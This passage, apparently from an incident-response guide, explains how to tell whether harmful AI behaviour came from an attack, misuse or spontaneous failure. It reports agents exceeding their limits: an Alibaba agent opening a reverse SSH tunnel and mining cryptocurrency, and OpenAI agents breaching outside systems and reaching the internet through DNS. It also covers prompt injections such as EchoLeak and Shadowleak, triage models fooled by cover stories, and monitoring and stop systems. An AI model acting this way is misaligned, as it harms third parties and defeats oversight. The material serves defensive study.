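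A safe result on the old version does not rule out a prompt injection by an outsider. The new version may be easier to fool, or the old version may lack the ability to do what the injected text demands. Anthropic found a difference in ability when it tested whether its models could find the bug that had discarded Claude's reasoning. Given the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. A similar difference could cause an earlier version to fail at a harmful task.

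Responders also need to identify the exact version of the model involved, and its name may not be enough. During the routing error, two requests to Sonnet 4 could be handled differently depending on which server they reached. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that a provider may update or retire a model without notice between the incident and the investigation. They call for "model version attestation", a verifiable record that ties an output to the model, configuration, retrieved documents and serving software that produced it. Without this record, an outsider may be testing a different system from the one that failed.

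Responders can fail to reproduce a problem even when they have the right system. The compiler bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic never reproduced it on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the code there as a precaution. In 2026, two unrelated experiments hid the discarded-reasoning bug from Anthropic's engineers, who took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

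### How many replays are enough

An intermittent failure may not appear in a few replays. If it has probability *p* of occurring in each run and the runs are independent, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A failure that occurs in 1% of runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in ten runs, and about a 37% chance of not appearing in a hundred.

If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, responders need 299 runs to have at least a 95% chance of seeing it once or more. This is the smallest whole number *n* for which 0.99^*n* is no more than 0.05, since ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 is about 298.1. For rare failures, the number of runs needed is approximately three divided by the failure rate.

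Anthropic's misrouting rates show how quickly the number grows. The table treats each rate as the chance of a visible failure, but many misrouted requests still got acceptable answers, so the true numbers would be higher.

| Failure rate | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Sonnet 4, worst hour) | 3% | 18 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4, initially) | 85% | 373 |
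| 0.18% (peak on Amazon's cloud service) | 96% | 1,663 |
| 0.0004% (upper limit on Google's cloud service) | Over 99.9% | About 749,000 |

If 299 replays produce no failure, responders can be fairly confident that the failure rate under those conditions is below 1%, but they can't rule the failure out. At a rate of 0.1%, 299 replays would produce no failure about three times out of four, yet a service that handles a million requests a day would have a thousand failures in that time.

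Testing without the suspect input takes more runs than this, because responders have to compare two rates. Suppose the file goes astray in three of 299 runs with the email and in none of 299 without it. This is weak evidence that the email caused the failures. If the email made no difference, each failure would be about equally likely to occur in either group, so all three would occur in the group with the email about one time in eight. Five failures with the email and none without it would happen by chance about one time in 32. At a failure rate of 1%, responders would need roughly 500 runs in each group to expect five failures.

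Responders need far fewer runs when the suspect input has a strong effect. If the assistant sends the file in eight of ten runs with the email and in none of ten without it, chance alone would very rarely produce that difference. Responders can start with ten or twenty runs of each kind and continue only if the result is unclear. A negative result from such a short test rules out a strong effect under those conditions, but not a rare failure.

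These calculations assume independent runs, and that assumption can fail without anyone noticing. If responders reuse the same random seed, they may get the same answer 299 times. Under sticky routing, 299 requests in one session could all go to a healthy server, whereas spreading them across many sessions would give them a fair chance of reaching a faulty one. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include the temperature and the seed so that responders can reproduce the original settings. Responders should reproduce those settings but vary the seed between runs.

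### Traces outside the model

The sixth check is for indicators of compromise, which are traces that link activity to an intrusion, such as a stolen credential or an unfamiliar host name. A login from an unknown address just before someone altered the contact list would make an attack more likely. Finding no indicators is only weak evidence for the other causes, because a prompt injection needs no login and a capable intruder may leave few traces. Sometimes another company holds the records that match these traces, as happened after the Hugging Face intrusion.

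An agent can now produce these traces without an intruder. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes an example from the training of ROME, an agent built by a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Alibaba's cloud firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated the alerts as a conventional security incident, perhaps caused by badly configured network controls or an outside compromise.

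That classification was reasonable, since mining cryptocurrency is a familiar way for criminals to exploit stolen computing power. But the violations recurred across separate training runs, with no clear pattern in time. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the logs for those episodes showed that the agent had started the actions itself. In the most striking case, it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside the network that lets an outside machine in. It had also diverted processors from training to mining.

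The task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this. The team concluded that the behaviour had arisen spontaneously during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. The matching timestamps are good evidence that the agent carried out the actions, evidence that would have been hard to get from the firewall alone. A count of how many alerts matched, and of how many comparable episodes produced no alert, would make it stronger. If the agent was running code nearly all the time, many matches would occur by chance.

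The published evidence is thinner on whether anyone had prompted the agent. The team ruled out the agent's task prompts, but an agent that works on software also reads project files and tool output, and the team does not report searching these for planted instructions. The team also does not identify who controlled the machine at the other end of the tunnel or who would have received the mined currency, the leads an investigator would follow to find a person behind the incident. Spontaneous failure is still the most plausible explanation of what the team reported, but the timestamps alone do not establish it.

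#### Signs of a human operator

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation, detected in September 2025, in which a group the company calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to break into other organisations. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, but this was misuse because people had chosen the targets and wanted the result.

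The best evidence of the people behind the operation was in their conversations with Claude. They told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. They divided the operation into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation, so an analyst who preserved the record of only one task might have found nothing wrong. They also stepped in to approve the move from scouting a network to attacking it, to authorise the use of stolen credentials, and to decide which data to take.

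Anthropic's breakdown of the work shows how little human activity an investigator may find. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target and developing a way in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. A random sample of the record would mostly show an AI system working alone.

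Anthropic also points to the speed of the operation, which made thousands of requests, several per second. No person could work that fast by hand, so the speed is good evidence of automation. It does not show whether a person ordered the break-in, because an agent that broke in without being asked could work equally fast. Victims who saw only the traffic on their own networks would have had much less evidence than Anthropic, which could read the false cover story.

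A legitimate security test would leave a similar pattern of chosen targets and approvals, so responders need to ask the target whether it agreed to a test. The deception and data theft make an innocent explanation very unlikely here. Anthropic also claims that the Chinese state sponsored the group. That is harder for outsiders to assess because its report contains no network addresses or other indicators they could check.

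Some signs of a skilled human adversary have become less useful. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it. It describes a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, then modified and rebuilt the malware until the products stopped detecting it. Quick adaptation to a defence used to suggest an attentive human, but these agents adapted automatically. People still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data across the operations in that report, so responders can look for evidence of both.

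### What investigators can establish with different access

Investigators' level of access determines which of the six checks they can run. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels. White-box investigators have the model's internals and its training data, as a developer usually does. Grey-box investigators have the logs, prompts, document stores and tool calls of a deployed system but not the model inside it, as is usual for a company that builds on another company's model. Black-box investigators, such as a regulator brought in afterwards, see only inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside.

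An invented case illustrates how investigators with access to different evidence can reach different conclusions. A financial firm's AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The firm compares its prompts, documents and tool records, and replays a suspicious entry from the document store. The entry alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the transaction checks ran as configured, so the firm has medium confidence in its account of what happened within its own systems. The model's developer examines the training data and traces the behaviour to poisoned examples with high confidence. The regulator can demonstrate harmful behaviour only in a substitute model, because the developer has updated the original. It cannot tell whether the cause was in the model or the input, and has low confidence in its conclusion.

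These grades describe the most that each position can support. The authors caution that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to repeat independently, so even a white-box result may indicate the cause but does not automatically prove it. They also note that nobody has yet tested their workflow on a body of real investigations.

Their list of possible causes includes a null hypothesis, in which a model that is working faithfully produces a harmful output without any attack. Investigators who include it must look for evidence of interference instead of inferring interference from the harm. This differs from Hoffmann's rule of presuming accident when motives are unclear, because a responder can keep the null hypothesis open while acting as though an intruder may be present. Failing to find an attack does not prove the null hypothesis, particularly for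 a black-box investigator who had little chance of finding one.

The null hypothesis is also narrower than spontaneous failure. No attacker caused Anthropic's three faults, but the software serving the model was broken, so the output did not come from a system working faithfully. Responders who use the list would do well to add ordinary software faults and misuse by authorised users.

An investigator's access rarely fits one level. In 2025 Anthropic had its models, servers and change records, but its privacy controls limited when engineers could read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so it lacked some of the examples it needed to reproduce the failures. A customer may have the conversations but not the model. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, investigating the decline in Claude Code in spring 2026, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760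 tool calls. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. She could tell from these files that behaviour had changed, and when, but needed Anthropic's records to separate the three product changes that caused it.

Outsiders face the same limit with attacks. From public information on EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Ezell and colleagues could tell that a malicious email had reached the assistant and that its safeguards had not stopped it, but not whether the model had misclassified the hidden commands as a trusted request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and outputs, the model's reasoning, and the change records for Microsoft's defences.

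Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, but had agreed to store nothing for some approved customers. They recommend a default period that companies can extend when an incident needs investigation. The default period matters most when nobody recognises a failure at first. Anthropic's routing error began on 5 August 2025, and the company announced the root causes 38 days later. A company that deleted records after 30 days would already have lost the earliest examples by then.

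## Deciding before the cause is known

Anthropic identified the root causes of its 2025 faults more than five weeks after the first one began. Responders who suspect an intruder have to decide much sooner whether to close accounts or cut off an agent's access. They can decide without knowing the cause if they can roughly estimate how likely each cause is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

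### Updating on each finding

Responders can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a new finding should change the probability they give each cause. They start with a prior for each cause, which is its probability before they see the finding. They then estimate the finding's likelihood under each cause, meaning how often they would expect to see it if that were the true cause. They multiply each prior by its likelihood and divide each product by the sum of all the products, so that the results add up to 1. These results are called posteriors, and they become the priors for the next finding.

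This example uses invented numbers. An AI assistant that anyone can sign up for has emailed people invoices for goods they never ordered. An attacker may have tampered with its instructions, fraudsters may have told it to send the invoices, or the billing software may be faulty. The responders start with probabilities of 0.15 for attack, 0.25 for misuse and 0.60 for spontaneous failure.

The responders find that all the invoices came from three new accounts. A fault would seldom be confined to three new accounts, but an adversary might well open some for the purpose. The responders put the likelihood of this finding at 0.5 under attack, 0.6 under misuse and 0.05 under spontaneous failure. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.075, 0.15 and 0.03. Dividing each by their total, 0.255, gives about 0.29, 0.59 and 0.12, so misuse is now the most likely explanation.

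Engineers then replay the incident in an isolated copy of the system with the users' text removed, and the assistant still writes the invoices. The probability of this result is 0.8 if the cause is a fault, 0.05 if it is the fraudsters' requests, and 0.1 if it is an attack. The probability is higher for an attack than for the requests because an attacker might have planted instructions outside the users' messages.

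| Cause | Prior | Likelihood of clustering in new accounts | Updated | Likelihood of recurring without users' text | Updated again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.19 |
| Misuse | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Spontaneous failure | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

The calculation assumes that, for a given cause, neither finding makes the other more or less likely. Teams can easily break this assumption by counting one clue twice. If the responders entered "three new accounts" and then "three accounts opened this week" as separate findings, the calculated probability of spontaneous failure would fall from 0.12 to about 0.01, although they had learned nothing new. The calculation also assumes that the incident has exactly one of the three causes, which is not true of every incident.

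The likelihoods are estimates too. Anthropic's routing fault, for example, did cluster by user. If the responders thought something similar could happen here, they might raise the likelihood of clustering under spontaneous failure from 0.05 to 0.2, which would raise the final probability of spontaneous failure from 0.62 to 0.86.

### When to guard against an adversary

Attack and misuse both involve an adversary, and together they have a probability of about 0.38 at the end of the example. Whether that is enough to act on depends on how much would be lost by acting wrongly. Let *p* be the probability of an adversary, *F* the loss from a needless adversarial response, and *M* the loss from missing an adversary. Both losses are measured relative to the right choice.

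If the responders guard against an adversary, their expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because they lose something only when there is no adversary. If they don't, it is *p* × *M*. Guarding is the better choice when *p* × *M* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose a needless response causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed adversary causes a loss of 9. The threshold for guarding against an adversary is then 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, and the probability of an adversary, 0.38, is well above it. Ignoring that possibility has an expected loss of about 3.5 units, compared with about 0.6 for guarding against it. The responders should therefore guard against an adversary even though spontaneous failure is the most likely cause. Engineers can look for the billing fault at the same time.

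The responders don't need to know precisely how much harm each mistake would do. At a 0.38 probability of an adversary, guarding against one is worthwhile whenever missing it would do more than 1.6 times as much harm as responding needlessly. To bring the probability below 0.1, they would need a further finding nearly six times as likely under spontaneous failure as under an adversary.

A single threshold for the whole response is too crude, though, because some steps involve much smaller losses than others. The next table keeps the loss from a missed adversary at 9 and varies the loss from taking the step.

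| Step | Cost if needless | Threshold | Decision at 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the full context, logs and tool records | 0.1 | 0.01 | Do it |
| Suspend the three accounts and replace the assistant's passwords | 1 | 0.10 | Do it |
| Shut the assistant down for all customers | 9 | 0.50 | Hold off |

Once the responders have suspended the accounts, a remaining adversary can probably do less damage, which further raises the threshold for a shutdown. But a shutdown would also stop a billing fault from sending more invoices. The responders should consider that benefit before they decide to hold off, because if it is large, the shutdown isn't needless even when there is no adversary.

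### Where the priors could come from

In the invoice example, the two findings almost cancel out. The probability of an adversary was 0.40 before the responders investigated and 0.38 afterwards, so the answer depends mainly on their initial estimates. These should come from base rates, meaning how often each cause is responsible for incidents of this kind, but good base rates for AI incidents are hard to find.

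*Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026) examined skills, which are add-ons, usually written by third parties, that give an agent new abilities such as reading files or using passwords. It compared the declared abilities of 49,943 skills in the public OpenClaw registry with what their code and instructions actually did, and found 250,706 deviations. Fixed rules and a language model then classified 163,754 of these by apparent intent, attributing 81.1% to developer oversight, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to adversarial intent.

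The 19% figure describes deviations, so it may not be the right prior for an adversary in an incident. A deviation is a property of a piece of software, and most deviations may never harm anyone. For example, an undeclared ability to read files becomes an incident only if something goes wrong when an agent uses it. The proportion of adversaries could be higher or lower among incidents than among deviations, and the study gives no way to convert one into the other.

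The intent labels are also less certain than such precise percentages make them look. The 81.1% includes 8,004 deviations that the classifier found ambiguous, and without them the split is 80.1% to 19.9%. Wu and colleagues had people check a sample of the detected capabilities, but not the intent labels. They caution that a label such as "documentation error" describes the software, not the developer's state of mind.

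The choice of reference class, the group of cases that supplies the base rate, matters even more. Among undeclared capabilities, the adversarial share was 10% for those involving files, 37% for network access, 56% for credentials and 96% for instructions that try to control the agent. The study also rated 8.8% of skills malicious, counting whole skills instead of deviations. If the responders in the invoice example kept their evidence and their ratio of attack to misuse, but took 10% as the prior for an adversary, they would arrive at a probability of about 0.09 and stand down. With a prior of 18.9% they would arrive at 0.18, and with 96% at 0.96.

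Incident databases do record incidents, but their raw counts are misleading. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, explains that a count combines how readily people notice and report an incident, how widely people use the systems involved, and how often each use causes harm. A responder choosing a prior wants to know how often use causes harm, but can't work that out from the total.

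Suppose 100 attacks and 900 spontaneous failures occur in a year, and reporters cover half of the attacks and one in twenty of the failures. A database built from their stories would contain 50 attacks and 45 failures. Anyone who took a base rate from it would estimate a 53% chance that an incident is an attack, when the true figure is 10%. These numbers are invented, but the bias is plausible because news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm.

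An entry in an incident database can represent one case or many. To test their method, Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which an AI system had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who were seeking support. They found two matching entries for 2024, describing two cases, and 12 for 2025, three of which reported safety tests. Because some of the 2025 entries summarised a problem across many users, the 12 represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least five-thousandfold.

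The framework deals with these problems partly by comparing one period with the next, since a constant bias affects a trend less than a total. This helps little with a prior, which is a share at one moment. The framework's ranking of evidence is more useful to responders. It puts direct measurement from an authoritative source first, then estimates pieced together from partial sources, then ranges from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of a hundred, or the experts can't agree, the analyst should decline to give an estimate.

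An organisation's own closed incidents probably offer the closest thing to a direct measurement of the prior, provided that someone later confirmed the causes. If the records contain only first classifications, a team that habitually blamed outsiders will start the next incident with a high prior for outsiders. Responders without usable records still have to decide, but they can repeat the calculation with a low and a high prior. If both give the same decision, they needn't settle which prior is right. If the decision changes, as it does between 10% and 18.9% in the invoice example, it depends on the prior, and a minor precaution is easier to defend than standing down.

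### When a language model does the sorting

Security teams increasingly have more alerts than analysts can read, and a language model can dismiss the harmless ones. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested how safe this is in a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its systems. The simulation produced 26 types of attack along with ordinary activity that resembled them. Software combined weak signals about the same person, device or service into alerts with a risk score, then sent each alert and up to 25 of its underlying events to a language model. If the model judged an alert harmless with a stated confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed it.

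In a two-day run, Gemini 3.1 flash-lite cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to 2.7, but it also closed 31 of the 59 alerts that showed it part of an attack. One attack can raise several alerts, so it may still have an open alert after others are closed, but 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected were left with none. The more capable Gemini 4 closed 21 of the 59 alerts and left 12 of the 39 attacks with no open alert.

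Canale then allowed the model to close an alert only when it stated a confidence of at least 0.9 and the separate risk score was below 0.9. This rule reduced the number of attack alerts that flash-lite closed from 31 to 17 and the number of attacks it lost from 17 to 11, but it added 4.6 false alarms a day.

The confidence half of the rule is weaker. Several small models that Canale trained for the task output a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so a confidence threshold could not separate their good answers from their bad ones. The two Gemini models' confidence estimates had Brier scores of 0.25 and 0.18. A Brier score is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the actual outcome, so answering "50%" every time would give 0.25.

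Training can also build in a poor threshold without anyone choosing one. When Canale used reinforcement learning on a small model, the reward was 1 for closing a false alarm, 0 for sending it to an analyst, 0.5 for sending an attack to an analyst and −1 for closing an attack. Compared with the correct verdict, a needless review therefore lowered the reward by 1 and a missed attack lowered it by 1.5. By the formula above, closing an alert earned a higher expected reward whenever the probability of an attack was below 1 / (1 + 1.5), or 0.4. A responder with the costs in the invoice example would investigate anything above 0.1.

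Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had never seen. The figure rose in all six training runs, to between 43% and 86%. Canale suggests that the reward may explain the increase but could not test this directly. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack gave mixed results.

The model was more useful when fixed rules were applied first. In the full system, any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more went straight to analysts. Across three simulated periods, this rule and a similar one for rare, severe signals sent analysts 102 of the 127 detected attacks, regardless of the model's answer. The other 25 depended on the model, and Gemini 4 lost none of them, although it lost four in three further periods. Wu and colleagues also let fixed rules overrule a model that had classified a skill as safe. In one real skill, the rules caught a hidden program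 that the model had passed and that would have let an outsider control the machine.

An attacker can also write text to mislead the model. In Canale's tests, another AI model played the attacker. It wrote text for fields that an attacker controls, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Within eight attempts, flash-lite dismissed 56% of the attacks that it had not already dismissed. Plain orders to ignore the alert rarely worked, but cover stories did, such as a claim that the site's engineers had authorised a debugging tool for an urgent repair. A triage team should look up any ticket number or approval that appears in an alert, because the suspect may have written it.

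These results come from a single-author simulation of ordinary computer attacks and harmless activity. It did not test whether the model could distinguish an attack from an AI system misbehaving on its own. The simulated company also had about 49 attacks a day among 200 employees. At a realistic, lower attack rate, false alarms would make up a far larger share of the queue.

### OpenAI's half-hour rule

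Responders can act without naming a cause if they agree beforehand on what to do when they don't know it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI expanded its use of AI monitors that check a model's reasoning and actions for signs of deception, data theft or evasion of safeguards. OpenAI calls in staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot "conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

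This reverses the usual burden of proof. A team that is still arguing after half an hour about whether it has an intruder, a bug or a disobedient model must pause regardless. The word "conclusively" sets the threshold for pausing close to zero, which is reasonable if a pause loses a few hours of computing and the agent might otherwise break into another company's systems. It would be harder to justify for a hospital's diagnostic system, where a pause could itself injure someone.

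The half hour comes on top of OpenAI's separate target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity, so an hour could pass before a pause even if everyone meets the targets.

The rule also depends on what counts as a false positive. On 27 June 2026, before the rule existed, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a search across many machines for open connections) inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to agents taking a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The alert was correct, and identifying the job responsible did not make the activity harmless. A team today might still treat such an alert as false because it had been explained. The rule would be safer if it counted an alert as false only when the behaviour had not occurred or someone had authorised that specific behaviour.

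A later incident showed that pausing can take much longer than deciding. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, the monitor detected this about 15 minutes later and a person began reviewing it three minutes after that, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, adds that the automatic stop failed and engineers had to stop the run by hand.

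The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI has since introduced. Before a model produces an answer, the software running it must get permission from Control Room. A person or the monitor can order a stop, and the model then stops within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down or someone interferes with it, it blocks all requests until the service recovers. OpenAI applied this arrangement first to its frontier research. Like the half-hour rule, it makes stopping the default when information is missing.

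Stopping automatically also has drawbacks. In Canale's simulation, automatic action on a model's verdicts contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes. Having people review every alert contained 32 in a median of 28.7 minutes, but took 76 reviews a day instead of 6. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day interrupted harmless activity. That error rate may be acceptable for pausing an experiment that staff can restart, but much less so for locking customers out of their accounts.

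### Who gains from the label

The people who classify an incident often have a stake in the answer. A company looks like a victim if it can attribute harmful output to an outsider, and it can present its product and management as sound if it can blame a rogue employee.

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions about baseball and video games. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" by an employee, who had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its code review. In February, an xAI co-founder had also blamed an employee for an instruction to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that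 xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved in the May change.

The company's account may well be true. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tested Grok at the time, also thought that someone had deliberately written the response in, because the answers were so consistent. She suspected that the person had then made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. "Unauthorized" means that the employee lacked permission to make the change, whatever the motive. The word also draws attention away from the review process that let one person alter a public chatbot at 3:15 in the morning, although xAI did promise to tighten that process.

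Under Bayes' rule, the weight to give a company's announcement that an employee caused an incident depends on how much more likely the company would be to blame an employee if one were responsible than if not. If the company would say much the same in both cases, the announcement should hardly change anyone's mind. A change log showing which account altered the instructions, and when, would be better evidence because it is harder to fabricate. xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions, which lets outsiders inspect the current text but doesn't show who changed it in May.

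Incentives can favour an innocent explanation as well. A research team has reason to accept an explanation that lets its experiment continue, and a company may prefer to announce a glitch rather than a break-in. An analyst whose manager counts closed tickets faces much the same payoffs as Canale's model. An organisation can reduce these pressures by having someone outside the affected team estimate the likelihoods. Recording the evidence with each classification also helps, and lets later responders check the reasoning even if they distrust the conclusion.

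### When to reopen a classification

A first classification is less dangerous if the responders write down, when they make it, what would change their minds. Containment often provides the first test. In the invoice example, if the invoices keep coming after the team suspends the three accounts, a fault becomes more likely, though the adversary may instead have another way in. If the invoices stop at once, the accounts were probably involved. In either case, the team should update its probabilities and change the classification if the new figure crosses the threshold for any step, whether or not they have already taken it.

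A rise in the possible damage is also a reason to reopen the classification, even if the likely cause stays the same. If the invoicing assistant turns out to hold a password for the company's bank account, missing an adversary might cause 99 units of damage instead of 9, and the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.01. OpenAI plans to have certain behaviours trigger escalation according to their severity. These include attempts to get past a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting round another organisation's security controls. The plan also specifies who may decide to pause an activity, isolate a system or approve its return to service. The classification is worth reviewing before approving a return to service, deleting logs or making a public statement about the cause, since all three are hard to undo.

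Responders should also revisit a classification if an inference behind it proves wrong. Mediafax reports that after the September incident, OpenAI found it had misread some earlier alerts. When an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI had taken this as a sign that the agent had not reached the outside world, even though its requests had gone out. Every alert closed on that reasoning needed to be reviewed again. A wider review of past activity had already uncovered an incident on 18 June, in which an agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health services portal. OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

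Some classifications also need a review date, because there may be no event to prompt a review. After the advice of 27 June to let the cybersecurity test continue, agents kept using the compromised software until it became unavailable late on 4 July. OpenAI's responders found an unauthorised user account, and evidence that someone or something had gained administrator control, only while restoring the software the next day. A review on 28 June would have taken place a week before that discovery.

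## Incidents with more than one cause

Investigators who reopen a classification sometimes find that it was right but incomplete. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, reported that the company's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added two faults in the models' own behaviour to that explanation.

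The label "mixed" covers at least three ways that causes can combine, and each needs a different response. An engineer who saw only that label would not know whether to repair the network, retrain the model or look for an intruder.

In one kind of mixed-cause incident, an adversary exploits a design flaw. For example, a stranger's email tells a company's assistant to send out a customer's file, and the assistant does so because its design lets it act on the instruction. Another sender could still exploit the flaw if the company only blocks the stranger, and the company won't learn what else the stranger took if it only repairs the flaw.

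In some incidents, a user's misuse draws out behaviour that the developer did not foresee. Hoffmann describes antisemitic groups that labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched queries to the text beside pictures, so people who searched for that phrase saw the ovens first. The search was working as designed when the groups used it maliciously. Hoffmann classifies the case as misuse, although one could argue that it was data poisoning, since the groups planted the labels that the search relied on.

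A model can also break into a victim's systems with no adversary involved, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This may not count as a mixed cause, because everything that went wrong on the developer's side may have been spontaneous failure. But the victim still has to replace its stolen passwords, and the developer has no culprit to pursue.

### What to record

A record with five fields can preserve these differences. For example, a stranger might write an email telling the assistant to send him a customer's file, and an unrelated bug might send the same file to forty other people.

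| Field | Entry | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what started it | The stranger's email started the first leak; a software update started the second | High |
| Whether anyone intended harm | The stranger probably did; nobody intended the forty copies | Medium for the stranger, high for the copies |
| Which weakness allowed it | The assistant obeys instructions in email; the delivery software mixes up recipients | High |
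| Which safeguard failed | The filter for suspicious email missed the message; nothing checked recipients before sending | Medium for the filter, high for the missing check |
| Whose viewpoint the label takes | The company that runs the assistant | High |

The entries list what each cause contributed, so a reader can see that fixing the delivery software would have protected forty people, but the stranger would still have had the file.

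Each field needs its own confidence rating because the evidence for different fields comes from different places. The company can inspect its filter, but it may never find out who the stranger is. If it rated the whole record "medium" confidence, readers would doubt the software fault, which is certain, and put too much trust in the guess about motive. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's invented case, a financial firm, a model developer and a regulator investigate the same assistant, and each could fill in some fields better than the others.

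The weakness field will often need several entries. Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of an agent incident into three kinds. System factors come from training and design, contextual factors come from the task and the material the agent reads, and cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands or decides. The cognitive error is the most immediate cause of the harm, but it arises from the other two. For example, when a web page hijacks an agent, better cleaning of inputs would address the system factor, and blocking pages known to carry malicious text would address the contextual one. Different organisations may have to make these repairs, so each entry should name who can make the repair it calls for. Some factors fit two categories, and Ezell and colleagues advise choosing whichever makes the repair easier to find.

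People filling in the form can easily leave out the viewpoint field because they know who they are. Later readers don't, and the parties may have seen different things. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes Shadowleak, a demonstration in which researchers used a crafted email to extract data from an inbox connected to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so a customer might have found no trace of the leak in its browsers or on its computers. The customer could then have honestly entered "no sign of data loss", although that entry would have been wrong from OpenAI's viewpoint.

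### Would it have happened anyway?

Responders can apply the but-for test from negligence law to each proposed cause by asking whether the harm would have occurred without it. The stranger would not have received the file without sending his email, so the email passes the test for that leak. It fails the test for the forty copies, which the bug would have sent anyway. Responders therefore have to specify the harm before they test its causes.

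With a model, the answer is usually a change in probability, which responders can estimate with a replay test.

Several causes can pass the test for the same harm. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report OpenAI's explanation that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the flattery in combination. If so, withdrawing any one of them might have prevented the problem, but testing each on its own would not have revealed it. Responders should therefore test the complete system without the suspected cause, as well as testing that cause in isolation.

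The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough. Suppose the email tells the assistant to send the stranger the file, and a thief's change to the contact list would have sent him the same file that afternoon. He would still get the file if only one of these causes were removed, so neither passes the test, even though removing both would have kept the file safe.

To check whether either of two causes could have produced the harm alone, responders can remove both and then restore them one at a time. If the harm disappears when both are removed and returns when either is restored, each cause was sufficient and both need repair. Testing every combination of three suspected causes already takes eight tests, so a team with many suspected causes will have to test the most likely pairs first.

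### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers at Aim Security discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025, combined an adversary's instruction with a design flaw. The paper *EchoLeak* describes a scenario in which the attacker was an outsider who could not query Copilot and had no access within the company, but could send email. Copilot could read both an employee's email and the internal files open to that employee.

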